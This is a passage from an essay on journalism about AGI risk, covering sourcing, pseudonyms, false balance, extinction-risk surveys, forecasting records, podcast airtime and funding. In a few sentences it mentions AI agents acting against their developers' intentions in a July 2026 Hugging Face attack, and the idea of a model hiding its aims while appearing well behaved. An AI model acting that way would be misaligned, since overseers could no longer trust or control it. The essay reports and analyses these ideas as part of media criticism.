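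In *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Marantz (2024) wrote about AI safety, rationalism and effective altruism for The New Yorker. Crowley, who also appears in that article, objected mainly that it focused on the people rather than their ideas. Many journalists do this on purpose. Kevin Roose told Jasmine Sun, a writer who was helping him with a book on the race to AGI, in an interview that the best way to convey an idea is often through a character. This approach works well for showing how somebody lives with a belief, but learning that a researcher is sincere, odd or frightened doesn't help readers judge whether the researcher is right.

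Sun began by asking friends for the most "AGI-pilled" person they knew, meaning the one most convinced that AGI was coming and would change everything. She then asked that person to persuade her that everyone would die, or that the laboratories were building a "machine god". After one such conversation in a café, a woman at the next table who had overheard it all told Sun the man was crazy. Asking for the most AGI-pilled person is a quick way to hear a position argued with conviction, but a bad way to learn what most believers think, because it selects for the extreme case.

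A conference can produce a similar bias without anyone asking for it. In summer 2025, Mills and Warner spent three days at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva that aimed to show how AI could serve humanity. They met humanitarians and academics, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Huawei were there too. According to Longview, the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair talked about using AI to develop a pill that would reset a person's age, and a Brazilian man paralysed from the neck down described driving a racing car with signals from his brain. Mills and Warner also tried the headset and the insect-sized drone from the accelerationists' episode, and Warner said the drone felt alive.

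All of this was good material for radio, and some of the technology could help people a great deal. But the organisers wanted to show AI's benefits, and exhibitors bring what works, so someone who had tried AI on a farm and given up had no reason to rent a stand. Sinclair was more careful than he needed to be at such an event and told the audience he could not promise results in the next few years.

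### Dinner with the head of OpenAI

Reporters have few substitutes for the heads of the laboratories, because hardly anyone else can say what a company intends. On 14 August 2025, a week after the troubled launch of its GPT-5 models, OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco for ten reporters to talk with Sam Altman. Casey Newton, who attended, describes the evening in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Altman brought his chief operating officer, the head of ChatGPT and members of the communications team. Everything said over dinner was on the record, but what the executives said over dessert was off the record and could not be published.

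These were generous terms. Newton writes that technology companies usually offer their chief executives for such dinners only if the whole evening is off the record. A reporter from The Verge wrote that no topic was off limits, in opening paragraphs reprinted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. Newton described the access as "damage control" after OpenAI cut users off from older models without warning and set off the largest user backlash in its history. He usually pays his own way at such events, so he gave $200 to the Committee to Protect Journalists in place of a share of the bill.

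The reporters still accepted some limits. OpenAI chose the date and the guests, and each reporter had little time for follow-up questions. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) puts the questioning at an hour and a half, which would be nine minutes per reporter, including the answers. The reporters also heard things over dessert that they could not share. A reporter cannot simply forget what an executive said, and readers have no way of knowing whether it affected the story.

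The article Axios published the next day is almost entirely Altman's statements. Even the "Yes, but" section, where a reader might expect an objection, consists of Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable if it did not have to pay for training new models. He may have been right, but nobody at the table could check the company's accounts. A reporter who waited a few days could have asked a financial analyst about the claim, but would have published after nine competitors.

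The reports also differ in their details. According to Axios, traffic to OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, doubled within 48 hours of the launch. According to Newton, Altman said that API revenue roughly doubled in that time. These are different measures, so both could be true. Newton warns that his phone struggled to pick up the conversation in the loud restaurant and that he relied partly on handwritten notes. He quotes Altman as saying that the company "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". Four days after the dinner, Roytburg (2025) reported the admission in Fortune under the headline *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, which extends "some things" to the whole launch.

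Reporters who refuse such invitations would never get to question the people who decide what to build. It is better to treat the dinner as one interview among several and publish the terms, as Newton did. Reporters may also have more bargaining power than they think. Roose told Sun that he sometimes hears people say on podcasts how much they hate journalists, even though he texts with them regularly.

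### People no institution speaks for

Many people with strong views on AGI have no book, company or institute behind them, so no press officer will offer them for interview. Reporters can look for them in comment sections, on forums and on chat servers. Longview's producers, for example, used Discord to approach Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors later charged with trying to kill Altman.

Roose used a careful version of this method in earlier reporting on YouTube and political extremism. He had spent months on studies and scattered anecdotes about the site's recommendation algorithm, and he wanted one person whose experience would make the subject clear. He found a video with a couple of dozen views in which Caleb Cain described how YouTube had drawn him from conventional liberalism to the far right. The video was hard to follow, but Roose called him. Roose knew that people misremember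 what they have watched, so he asked to see Cain's viewing history. He didn't think the story would work until Cain agreed to send all of it.

The history was valuable partly because it already existed when Roose called, so Cain could not have shaped it for him. Sun was planning to ask her newsletter's subscribers to walk her through their ChatGPT histories. Roose had considered something similar for his podcast but worried that people would curate their chats once they knew a journalist would ask about them. Similarly, when someone says that fear of AGI has changed their life, messages and posts from before the reporter's first contact are better evidence than an account given afterwards.

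Sun asked Roose about the objection that a reporter who searches for a striking character will find an edge case. Roose accepted the risk. He argued that accurate information is essential but that a dry account may not make people feel why an issue matters. This is a good reason to include a character, but one character's story does not show how common the experience is. Cain's history could show one man's path through YouTube, but Roose would have needed other evidence to say how many people had followed it. Forums make the problem worse because the people who post most are the easiest to find, while people who worry about AGI and read the discussion but never post will not appear in any search.

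People found this way may not understand what publicity will do to them. The Desk (2020) quotes Corbett, the New York Times's standards editor, who listed people "naïve about the impact publicity could have on them" among the hard cases in deciding whom to name. Sun has seen even young technology founders talk too freely in a first interview, unaware that a conversation with a reporter is on the record unless both sides agree otherwise, and then feel betrayed when the article appears. An anonymous forum user is likely to know even less, so the reporter should explain these rules before the first question.

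### Sources who use another name

Two disputes over pseudonyms have affected how people in this debate regard the press. The first began in 2020, when the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was preparing an article on the blog Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote the blog under his first and middle names, and it had a large following among people in technology. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalls learning that the paper had discovered his full name and wanted to print it. He deleted the whole blog in June 2020.

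The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out Alexander's case at the time in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*. He wrote that the article was going to be positive, but that the Times had decided its policy required Alexander's real surname. Alexander feared that publishing it would endanger him and his patients. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* adds that the Times had recently honoured requests for anonymity in roughly similar situations.

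The Times could appeal to a general principle, which Corbett described as balancing fairness and privacy against the paper's main goal of telling readers what it knows. Also, anyone could find the name through Google, and some of the blog's readers had already worked it out. Alexander admitted that he had not always guarded it well. He replied, in a passage quoted in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), that he had still done better than "have it get printed in the New York Times".

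Alexander has the stronger argument. A patient who looks up a psychiatrist's surname is far more likely to come across a Times article than an old clue on a forum, so printing the surname would have added to the risk. Readers would have gained little, because they could judge his essays on technology and the pandemic without it. The case for printing it is also weaker because anyone with a real need could already look it up easily.

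About 8,000 people signed a petition on Alexander's behalf. He left his job and started a new blog under his real name, so the Times was no longer exposing him when it published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" in February 2021. A second argument then began over the article itself. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson complained that the article, unlike The New Yorker's coverage, never gave Alexander a few uninterrupted sentences in his own voice. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* observes that people were treating several disputes as one, including the separate questions of whether the paper should have named Alexander and whether it had described his blog fairly.

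The second naming dispute concerned Verdon, whom Forbes identified on 1 December 2023 as the man behind "Beff Jezos", the best-known account of effective accelerationism. Deana, in *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, reports that the magazine's journalists used voice forensics and online research. Pirate Wires (2023) accused the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White of doxing, which means publishing someone's identity or private details against their wishes. It also objected that Verdon had given Forbes an interview under extreme emotional distress and that the article wrongly linked his posts to white supremacy. Pirate Wires reported that Baker-White and her editors had judged naming him to be in the public interest.

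Forbes had better grounds than the Times. Studio Dirt describes an account with about 67,000 followers that had helped spread the movement through jokes and essays, run by a man who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded an AI hardware company. Readers should know about his interest in the company when he urges the world to build AI faster. Forbes could have described his business without naming him, though that might have been enough for others to identify him. It could also have given him more time before asking for an interview.

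Verdon kept talking after he was named. Within a week he gave his side in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), with a co-founder of his movement among the other speakers. Two years later he gave a long interview to Longview, which used both his names. He had a company and a cause to promote, so his example is weak evidence of what an anonymous employee or a frightened student would do.

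The effect of the Times dispute is harder to judge. Aaronson (2021), in *Archive for February, 2021*, called the article a "hit piece" but promised to keep talking to journalists, including Metz. Metz spoke with one of his critics, ZMD, in March 2024, and ZMD published an edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. But people who decided to stop speaking to reporters had little reason to announce it. Chivers had also met with suspicion before the dispute began, so the Times cannot have caused all of it. Sun noticed that people became more guarded as soon as she had published one piece in a mainstream outlet, and felt she was repairing trust that someone else had broken.

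In both cases, the decision to name a source should depend on what readers could judge only if they knew the name. A reporter can raise this at the start, before the source has said anything they might regret, and explain what the outlet's policy allows.

### Who agrees to be recorded

However a reporter looks for speakers, some people will say no, and those who say yes are not typical of their camp. Suppose 100 people want governments to halt AGI. Twenty are almost certain that it would kill everyone, and 80 think the danger is smaller but too large to accept. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second would give an interview, the reporter can choose from ten people who are almost certain and eight who are not. A fifth of the camp would then supply more than half of its available speakers. Interviewing more people found the same way would not help, because the larger sample would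 have the same skew.

Some people accept interviews because the publicity serves their cause. Verdon started his movement to spread optimism, and a popular podcast helps him do that. Hoffman thinks fear is more persuasive than hope in any argument about a new technology, and he said he took part partly because public engagement is valuable. Neither motive makes a person's argument wrong. But accelerationists who would rather build than argue are harder to book, and they may hold milder views.

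People also choose careers partly because of what they already believe. In the first episode of *The Last Invention*, Roose says, based on conversations on and off the record, that most of those closest to the technology would be surprised if AI took more than about three years to outdo humans at nearly all mental tasks. But when Sun asked him how working in AI changes people, he pointed out that the field may attract those who already think about it in grandiose terms. A person who never believed in AGI is less likely to have joined a laboratory that was trying to build it. Agreement among the laboratory's staff is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people outside it.

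Reporters add to the problem by returning to the same names. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that Newton's article about AI sceptics was misleading because it focused almost entirely on him. He did not mind the scrutiny and described himself as one of the better-known sceptics. His fame is a good reason to interview him, but when one man represents a whole camp, everyone in it seems to share his mistakes.

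Interviewers can find more speakers by asking each source two questions at the end of the interview. The first is which opponent's argument the source has found hardest to answer. This wording helps because many people, if asked for their best opponent, will name someone they enjoy beating. If three pause advocates separately name the same economist, that economist is probably a better guest than the accelerationist with the most followers. The second question is which of the source's allies nobody interviews. The answer might be a government official, a safety engineer or the organiser of a small local group, and such people often know how a position works in practice.

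These questions have their own weakness, because people recommend those they know. A reporter who started with anyone from the Extropians' old email list, for example, could spend months interviewing a single circle of acquaintances. It is safer to start separate searches from several unconnected people, such as a laboratory researcher, a trade union official and a resident who opposes a data centre, and see whether their recommendations ever overlap.

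Reporters should also keep a list of everyone who refuses an interview and any reason they give. If every moderate accelerationist they asked declined and every fierce one accepted, the audience needs to hear that along with the interviews.

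## Testing claims and deciding how much room each camp gets

Once a reporter has recordings from several camps, someone has to decide which claims to check and how long each speaker gets. Journalists usually aim for balance by giving opposing sides a similar hearing. This works when the sides have similarly strong evidence, but otherwise it can mislead an audience even if every quotation is accurate.

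### False balance and forecasts

False balance means giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is unequal. In *Balance as bias*, an influential critique of the practice, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the papers' habit of balanced reporting had biased their coverage. If a reporter answers every climate scientist with a doubter, readers may think scientists are evenly split. They argued that the press had in this way helped public discussion of global warming drift away from the scientific discussion.

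The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the problem was real but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's study confused scientific findings with policy recommendations. The study treated the need for "mandatory and immediate action" as something scientists generally agreed on. But temperature measurements can't settle whether a government should tax fuel, because that also depends on costs and on what people value.

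Predictions about whether AI will kill everyone concern something that has never happened. Climate scientists had decades of temperature records to work from, but researchers forecasting the effects of superintelligence have no past cases to study. Experts disagree widely, so a programme can give similar time to a worried researcher and a calm one without misreporting the state of knowledge.

Giving guests equal time can still mislead listeners about smaller claims within the forecast. Guests can reasonably disagree about what the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face means for the future, but if one says that AI agents only ever do what their developers intend, the reporter should say that the evidence contradicts this.

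Policy questions need separate treatment too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 what rate of global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Equal time for "slow down" and "speed up" would represent that group quite well. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so equal time on that question would misrepresent them.

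### What AI researchers say about extinction

Reporters also often quote the 2023 survey for a 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. A random 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question includes disempowerment, "a 5% chance that everyone dies" would be a misquotation.

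In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, responds to the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers can't have produced the figure.

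This defence is awkward because it means that people who had hardly considered the question gave much the same answer as everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants why people worry about future AI risks, 55% said that misunderstandings of AI research explained the worry largely or almost entirely. A reporter who quotes the 5% as a sign of alarm should also know about that answer.

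The gap between the median and the mean comes from a minority with very high estimates. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70%. The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real survey, and the two highest answers account for most of it. A reporter could truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average estimate is 16%, that four in ten see at least a 10% chance, or that one in five puts it at 45% or more. Each statement would leave a different impression. The real answers were even more scattered, and Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

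"One in four" is even more ambiguous, because a headline that leaves out the noun could be giving either a probability or a share of people. Dario Amodei's reported 25% is his own estimate of the chance that things will go really badly, and people might survive some of those outcomes. "One in four researchers expects disaster" would be a count of people, and it could be true even if the median researcher thought disaster very unlikely.

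Small changes in wording can also affect survey results. Another random group in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the first group's, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be likelier than all the ways combined. The two groups' answers differed little, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second giving at least a 10% chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A reporter who wrote that fear of losing control was "double" the general fear would be exaggerating a gap of a few percentage points.

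The choice of people matters far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a nearly identical question put to the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about existential risk, so their answers represent only people who would do the same.

The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. It also asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress, so reporting that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" would omit the pace of progress that the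 estimate assumes. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or response rate, which a reporter should ask for.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting), 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same 2022 study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
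| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| The same experts | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Even the people who run a survey can describe it wrongly. In 2025 the institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average prediction was 23%. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of that scenario, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The two measures differ because someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of a panel to disagree.

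A reporter in a hurry might ask a chatbot what experts think, which introduces another distortion. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published opinion with most of the disagreement removed.

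### Predictions that could fail

Surveys help reporters judge whose views are typical, but not whose are right. To test the views themselves, a reporter can ask each guest for a dated prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by named people, Kevin Roose expected one or more AI companies to claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. At the end of 2027 anyone will be able to check this by reading the companies' announcements, though that will only test what companies say about their products. In the same collection, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gives humanity "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. This is hard to disprove, because if three years pass without a major event, one person will say the warning was false and another will say humanity decided without noticing.

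Each camp needs its own version of the question. Zitron, who said AI was already at its limits, could list tasks he expects no model to manage by the end of next year. Narayanan could say how many hospitals or courts he expects to rely on AI by 2030, and what number would convince him that adoption was fast after all. Hoffman could name a danger, such as pandemics, that AI should have measurably reduced by then. Verdon trusts markets to keep AI useful, so he could say how many customers he expects a company to lose if its agents attack somebody. The scouts could name an agreement that governments should have signed by a certain date if the narrow path is still open.

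The doomers' claims are harder to test, because if AI did kill everyone, no one would be left to confirm the prediction. But if they are right that developers can't choose what goals a model ends up with, then in the years before that, stronger models should keep doing things their developers tried to prevent. If models grew much more capable over several years while such incidents became rare, that would be evidence against Soares's view. He should say in advance whether he agrees, because otherwise a believer could explain good behaviour as a model hiding its aims.

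The guest and the reporter also need to agree on the wording of a prediction beforehand, because otherwise they could both claim to have been right. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released the models.

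Few people publish their failed predictions, so the exceptions are useful. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next 12 months, and its makers grade them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate means little unless you know how hard the questions were, because anyone can score 100% by predicting only near-certain events, such as AI companies releasing new models.

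### What the forecasting record shows

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. A listener who heard a chief executive promise something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

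Todd has a stake in this, because in March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also acknowledged that one of his own forecasts was wrong. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey run by the website AI Digest and open to anyone, the median forecasts for most 2025 benchmarks were close to the actual results. People who choose to forecast AI benchmarks probably follow the subject more closely than the public or the average superforecaster, which may account for much of the difference. The two results suggest that a reporter should ask how closely a forecaster follows AI rather than rely on a general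 reputation for good judgement.

Todd's finding counts against sceptics who said progress was about to stop. It is much weaker evidence about danger. A model can become very good at mathematics without becoming harder to control, and Soares and Hoffman disagree about whether capable systems would lead to everyone's death. The finding also does not refute Narayanan, because his forecast is about adoption.

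Forecasts of AI progress do bear indirectly on estimates of risk, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, partly because governments would have less time to adapt. Anyone who expected slow progress and has since changed their mind should therefore reconsider their estimate of the risk too, especially the superforecasters, who gave the lowest extinction estimate in the table and then, by Todd's count, were among the most wrong about progress. A reporter would need to ask them what their 0.38% was based on, because it deserves less weight now if it depended on AI remaining weak for decades, but their mistakes about benchmarks hardly affect it if it depended on a belief that humans are very hard to exterminate.

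Someone with a good record of forecasting technology may also be less reliable on other subjects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of a widely read scenario called AI 2027, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like, which he revisited in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that the essay's technical forecasts held up, including the arrival of chatbots that write notes to themselves and then of agents, while most of its forecasts about politics and culture did not. Whether AGI turns out badly will depend partly on what governments and companies do. So a guest who foresaw AI agents five years early deserves more attention on what models will do next than on whether Congress will act or a treaty will hold.

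### Executives' claims

Some critics of the press object to how much room doomers get, and others object that reporters repeat whatever technology executives tell them. Karl Bode combined the two complaints when he charged that the industry had persuaded journalists to believe the extinction story. The Axios article on Altman's dinner with reporters consisted almost entirely of Altman's own statements, which is the kind of reporting the second group dislikes.

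Todd's results complicate this complaint, because a reporter who believed the executives about the speed of progress would have been closer to the truth than one who believed the superforecasters. Executives see models before the public does and decide what their staff work on, so they are well placed to know what is coming. But this gives them no special credibility on whether their products are safe or their companies sound, and they have an interest in how those questions are answered.

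Reporters therefore need to handle forecasts and statements of fact differently. They can list each forecast with its date and check it when that date arrives. If the executive who made it returns for another interview, the first question can be about that forecast. A statement about the company itself can usually be checked against a document. Altman's remark about profits without training costs is a claim about accounts, so a reporter can ask to see them, and can also ask whether a company that stopped training models would keep its customers.

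Reporters should treat safety claims the same way. If an executive says a model passed its safety tests, the reporter should ask who ran the tests, what the pass mark was and whether an outsider has seen the results. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to insist on that last question, since much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's outside investigation.

If no document is available before the deadline, the article can say so in the same sentence as the claim. For example, a reporter could write, "Altman said the company would be profitable without training costs, but OpenAI has not published the accounts that would show this." This adds a few words, but readers don't have to work out for themselves that the only evidence came from the person with the most to gain.

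### An airtime audit of *The Last Invention*

Some aspects of a podcast's fairness are easy to measure, because its public feed lists the length, date and often the guests of every episode. The figures below come from Longview's feed for the five episodes of *The Last Invention* that each presented one camp.

| Camp | Release date | Minutes | Guests listed | Minutes per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
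| Doomers | 6 November 2025 | 57 | 5 | 11 |
| Scouts | 13 November 2025 | 55 | 4 | 14 |
| Accelerationists | 20 November 2025 | 54 | 5 | 11 |
| Populist right | 27 January 2026 | 52 | 2 | 26 |
| Sceptics | 20 February 2026 | 76 | 3 | 25 |

Longview gave the sceptics plenty of time but released their episode late. It was the longest of the 13 episodes released up to April 2026, and each sceptic had, on average, about twice as long as each guest in the doomers' episode. But the original eight-part series, which ran to about seven hours, ended on 20 November, and the sceptics' episode came out exactly three months later. Listeners who stopped at the end of the series heard three camps that all take the arrival of AGI seriously and disagree about what to do.

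The first three camp episodes are similar in length, but some of their guests had already appeared in the earlier episodes on the history of AI. Leahy is in four of the eight episodes, and the four scouts have nine appearances between them. The five guests in the accelerationists' episode appear only in that one, and Zitron, Marcus and Narayanan don't appear in the series until the February episode. So a listener heard from the worried camps several times before hearing an accelerationist make the case in person.

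Such an audit is crude, because episode lengths include narration, music and advertisements, and the guest list for the doomers' episode includes the journalist Keach Hagey, who was not there to argue that AI would kill everyone. A host can also give two camps equal time but be warm towards one and sharp with the other. With transcripts, a producer could count the words each person speaks and the number of times anyone challenges them. But the simple version takes less than an hour, and producers could do it before release, when they can still change the order.

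Readers can also use the guest list to check a complaint about the series. On the website of Blocked and Reported, another podcast, an anonymous listener who claimed to work in a field close to AI argued that doomers and accelerationists are on the same side, because both believe that thinking machines are coming. The listener wanted to hear fewer computer specialists and more linguists, developmental psychologists, neurologists and philosophers of mind, and suggested interviewing four women, including Emily Bender and Melanie Mitchell. This was one comment, written after nine minutes of listening, and another commenter replied that many experts in those fields take superintelligence seriously.

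It is largely right about belief in AGI in the original series, where all three camps with their own episodes accepted the premise. Other voices did appear, such as the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* is highly critical of the industry. She is in three episodes, but the producers used her to help tell the history and gave her no episode to argue a position. The February episode corrected much of this.

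Five of the 23 guests in the original series were women, and none of the nine who came later were. Three of the five are writers, and only Boeree argues for a camp at length. None of the four women the listener recommended was a guest. AI Impacts counted only about one woman in ten among the researchers it invited to its survey. The producers could fairly cite the scarcity of women in the field to defend a programme about how AI works, but that defence is weaker for a series about what AI will do to everybody.

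The complaint about people who study the mind is only partly right. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a first degree in experimental psychology, appears in three episodes, and Sam Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, appears in two. Bostrom and MacAskill are philosophers, though they don't mainly study the mind. But Marcus is the only cognitive scientist among those who argue a camp's case, and he does not appear until the eleventh episode.

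### Steelmanning and cross-examination

How much airtime a guest gets matters less than what the interviewer requires of them. Steelmanning means presenting a position in its strongest form before criticising it. Longview took this approach with the doomers and promised listeners "the best case for the worst case scenario". In cross-examination, the interviewer starts from doubt, interrupts, asks for evidence and returns to any question the guest has avoided.

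A steelman is better for an unfamiliar argument. Few listeners would follow Soares's comparison between training and evolution if the host objected to every sentence, and someone who has only heard a caricature of his view can't judge it. But nobody tests the argument while it is being made, and when an opponent responds a week later, the audience may have forgotten which step looked weak. Editors can also improve an argument so much that it no longer matches what most of its supporters believe, leaving listeners with a flattering picture of the camp.

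Cross-examination works better on people who have made the same speech many times. It suits factual claims, where the guest can either give a definite answer or avoid one. But it favors quick talkers, and a careful researcher who answers clumsily may sound guilty. Guests who expect a fight also prepare slogans, which is one reason a hostile interview can produce less information than a friendly one.

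An interviewer can use both in one conversation by first summarising the guest's argument until the guest agrees the summary is fair, then asking which step the guest is least sure of and spending the rest of the time there. With Hoffman, for example, the weak step is the size of the risk that AI itself adds, so the host should ask how he arrived at a low figure. With Soares, the host could accept for the moment that developers can't control a model's goals, and ask why this would lead to everyone's death instead of a series of expensive accidents that frighten governments into acting.

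Hosts risk presenting one camp's case in its strongest form while cross-examining another, though they rarely do this on purpose. They question views harder when they find them strange, and views they share seem to them to need no defence. One remedy is to write down the hardest question for each guest before the first recording and check during editing that the guest had to answer it.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

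Some critics think the extinction debate deserves less room. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called such narratives "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess unlikely disasters, takes that editorial as its main example and notes that the Washington Post published a similarly dismissive article a week later. The worry is that people have a limited amount of concern, so fear of extinction leaves less for biased algorithms or job losses.

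*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

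The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result does roughly match what the critics would predict. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses, and with that many, some will appear true by luck. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily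 have been chance.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but it doesn't address everything the critics fear. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public in September 2026 saw weeks of them. The experiments also measured individual readers' concern, while much of the competition for attention happens earlier, in newsrooms and parliaments. A front page has one lead story, and a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. To test for this effect, researchers would have to count articles or hearings on present harms before and after a surge in talk of extinction.

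Researchers don't seem to treat extinction and harms such as deepfakes as competing concerns. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about worsening inequality. These participants came from the same pool that gave the much-quoted 5%. A reporter who calls one of them about extinction can also ask about deepfakes and inequality.

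## Funding, ownership and the reporter's own ties

Three outside organisations fund the podcast Machine Gods: the Hewlett Foundation, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Emerson Collective, the philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs's organisation. The hosts, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, promised that funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They also plan to earn money from advertisements, live events and merchandise.

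The Tarbell grant needs the closest look, because Tarbell funds only journalism about AI and its main donors have taken a side in the debate.

### Who pays for Tarbell

Tarbell is a nonprofit founded in 2022. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes its main programme, which gives journalists three months of training and then places them in a newsroom such as TIME or CBS News for nine months. Tarbell itself pays each fellow up to $70,000.

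In October 2026 the Tarbell Center announced a much larger fund for whole newsrooms and shows. Tani (2026) broke the news in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* and described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and that most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Machine Gods received $480,000, and an NPR team that covers political power and influence received $250,000.

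Most of Tarbell's money comes from one donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's income since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave 89% of that, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave 8%. Both men also invested early in Anthropic, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Tarbell's main funders worry about AI and have also backed one of the companies its journalists cover.

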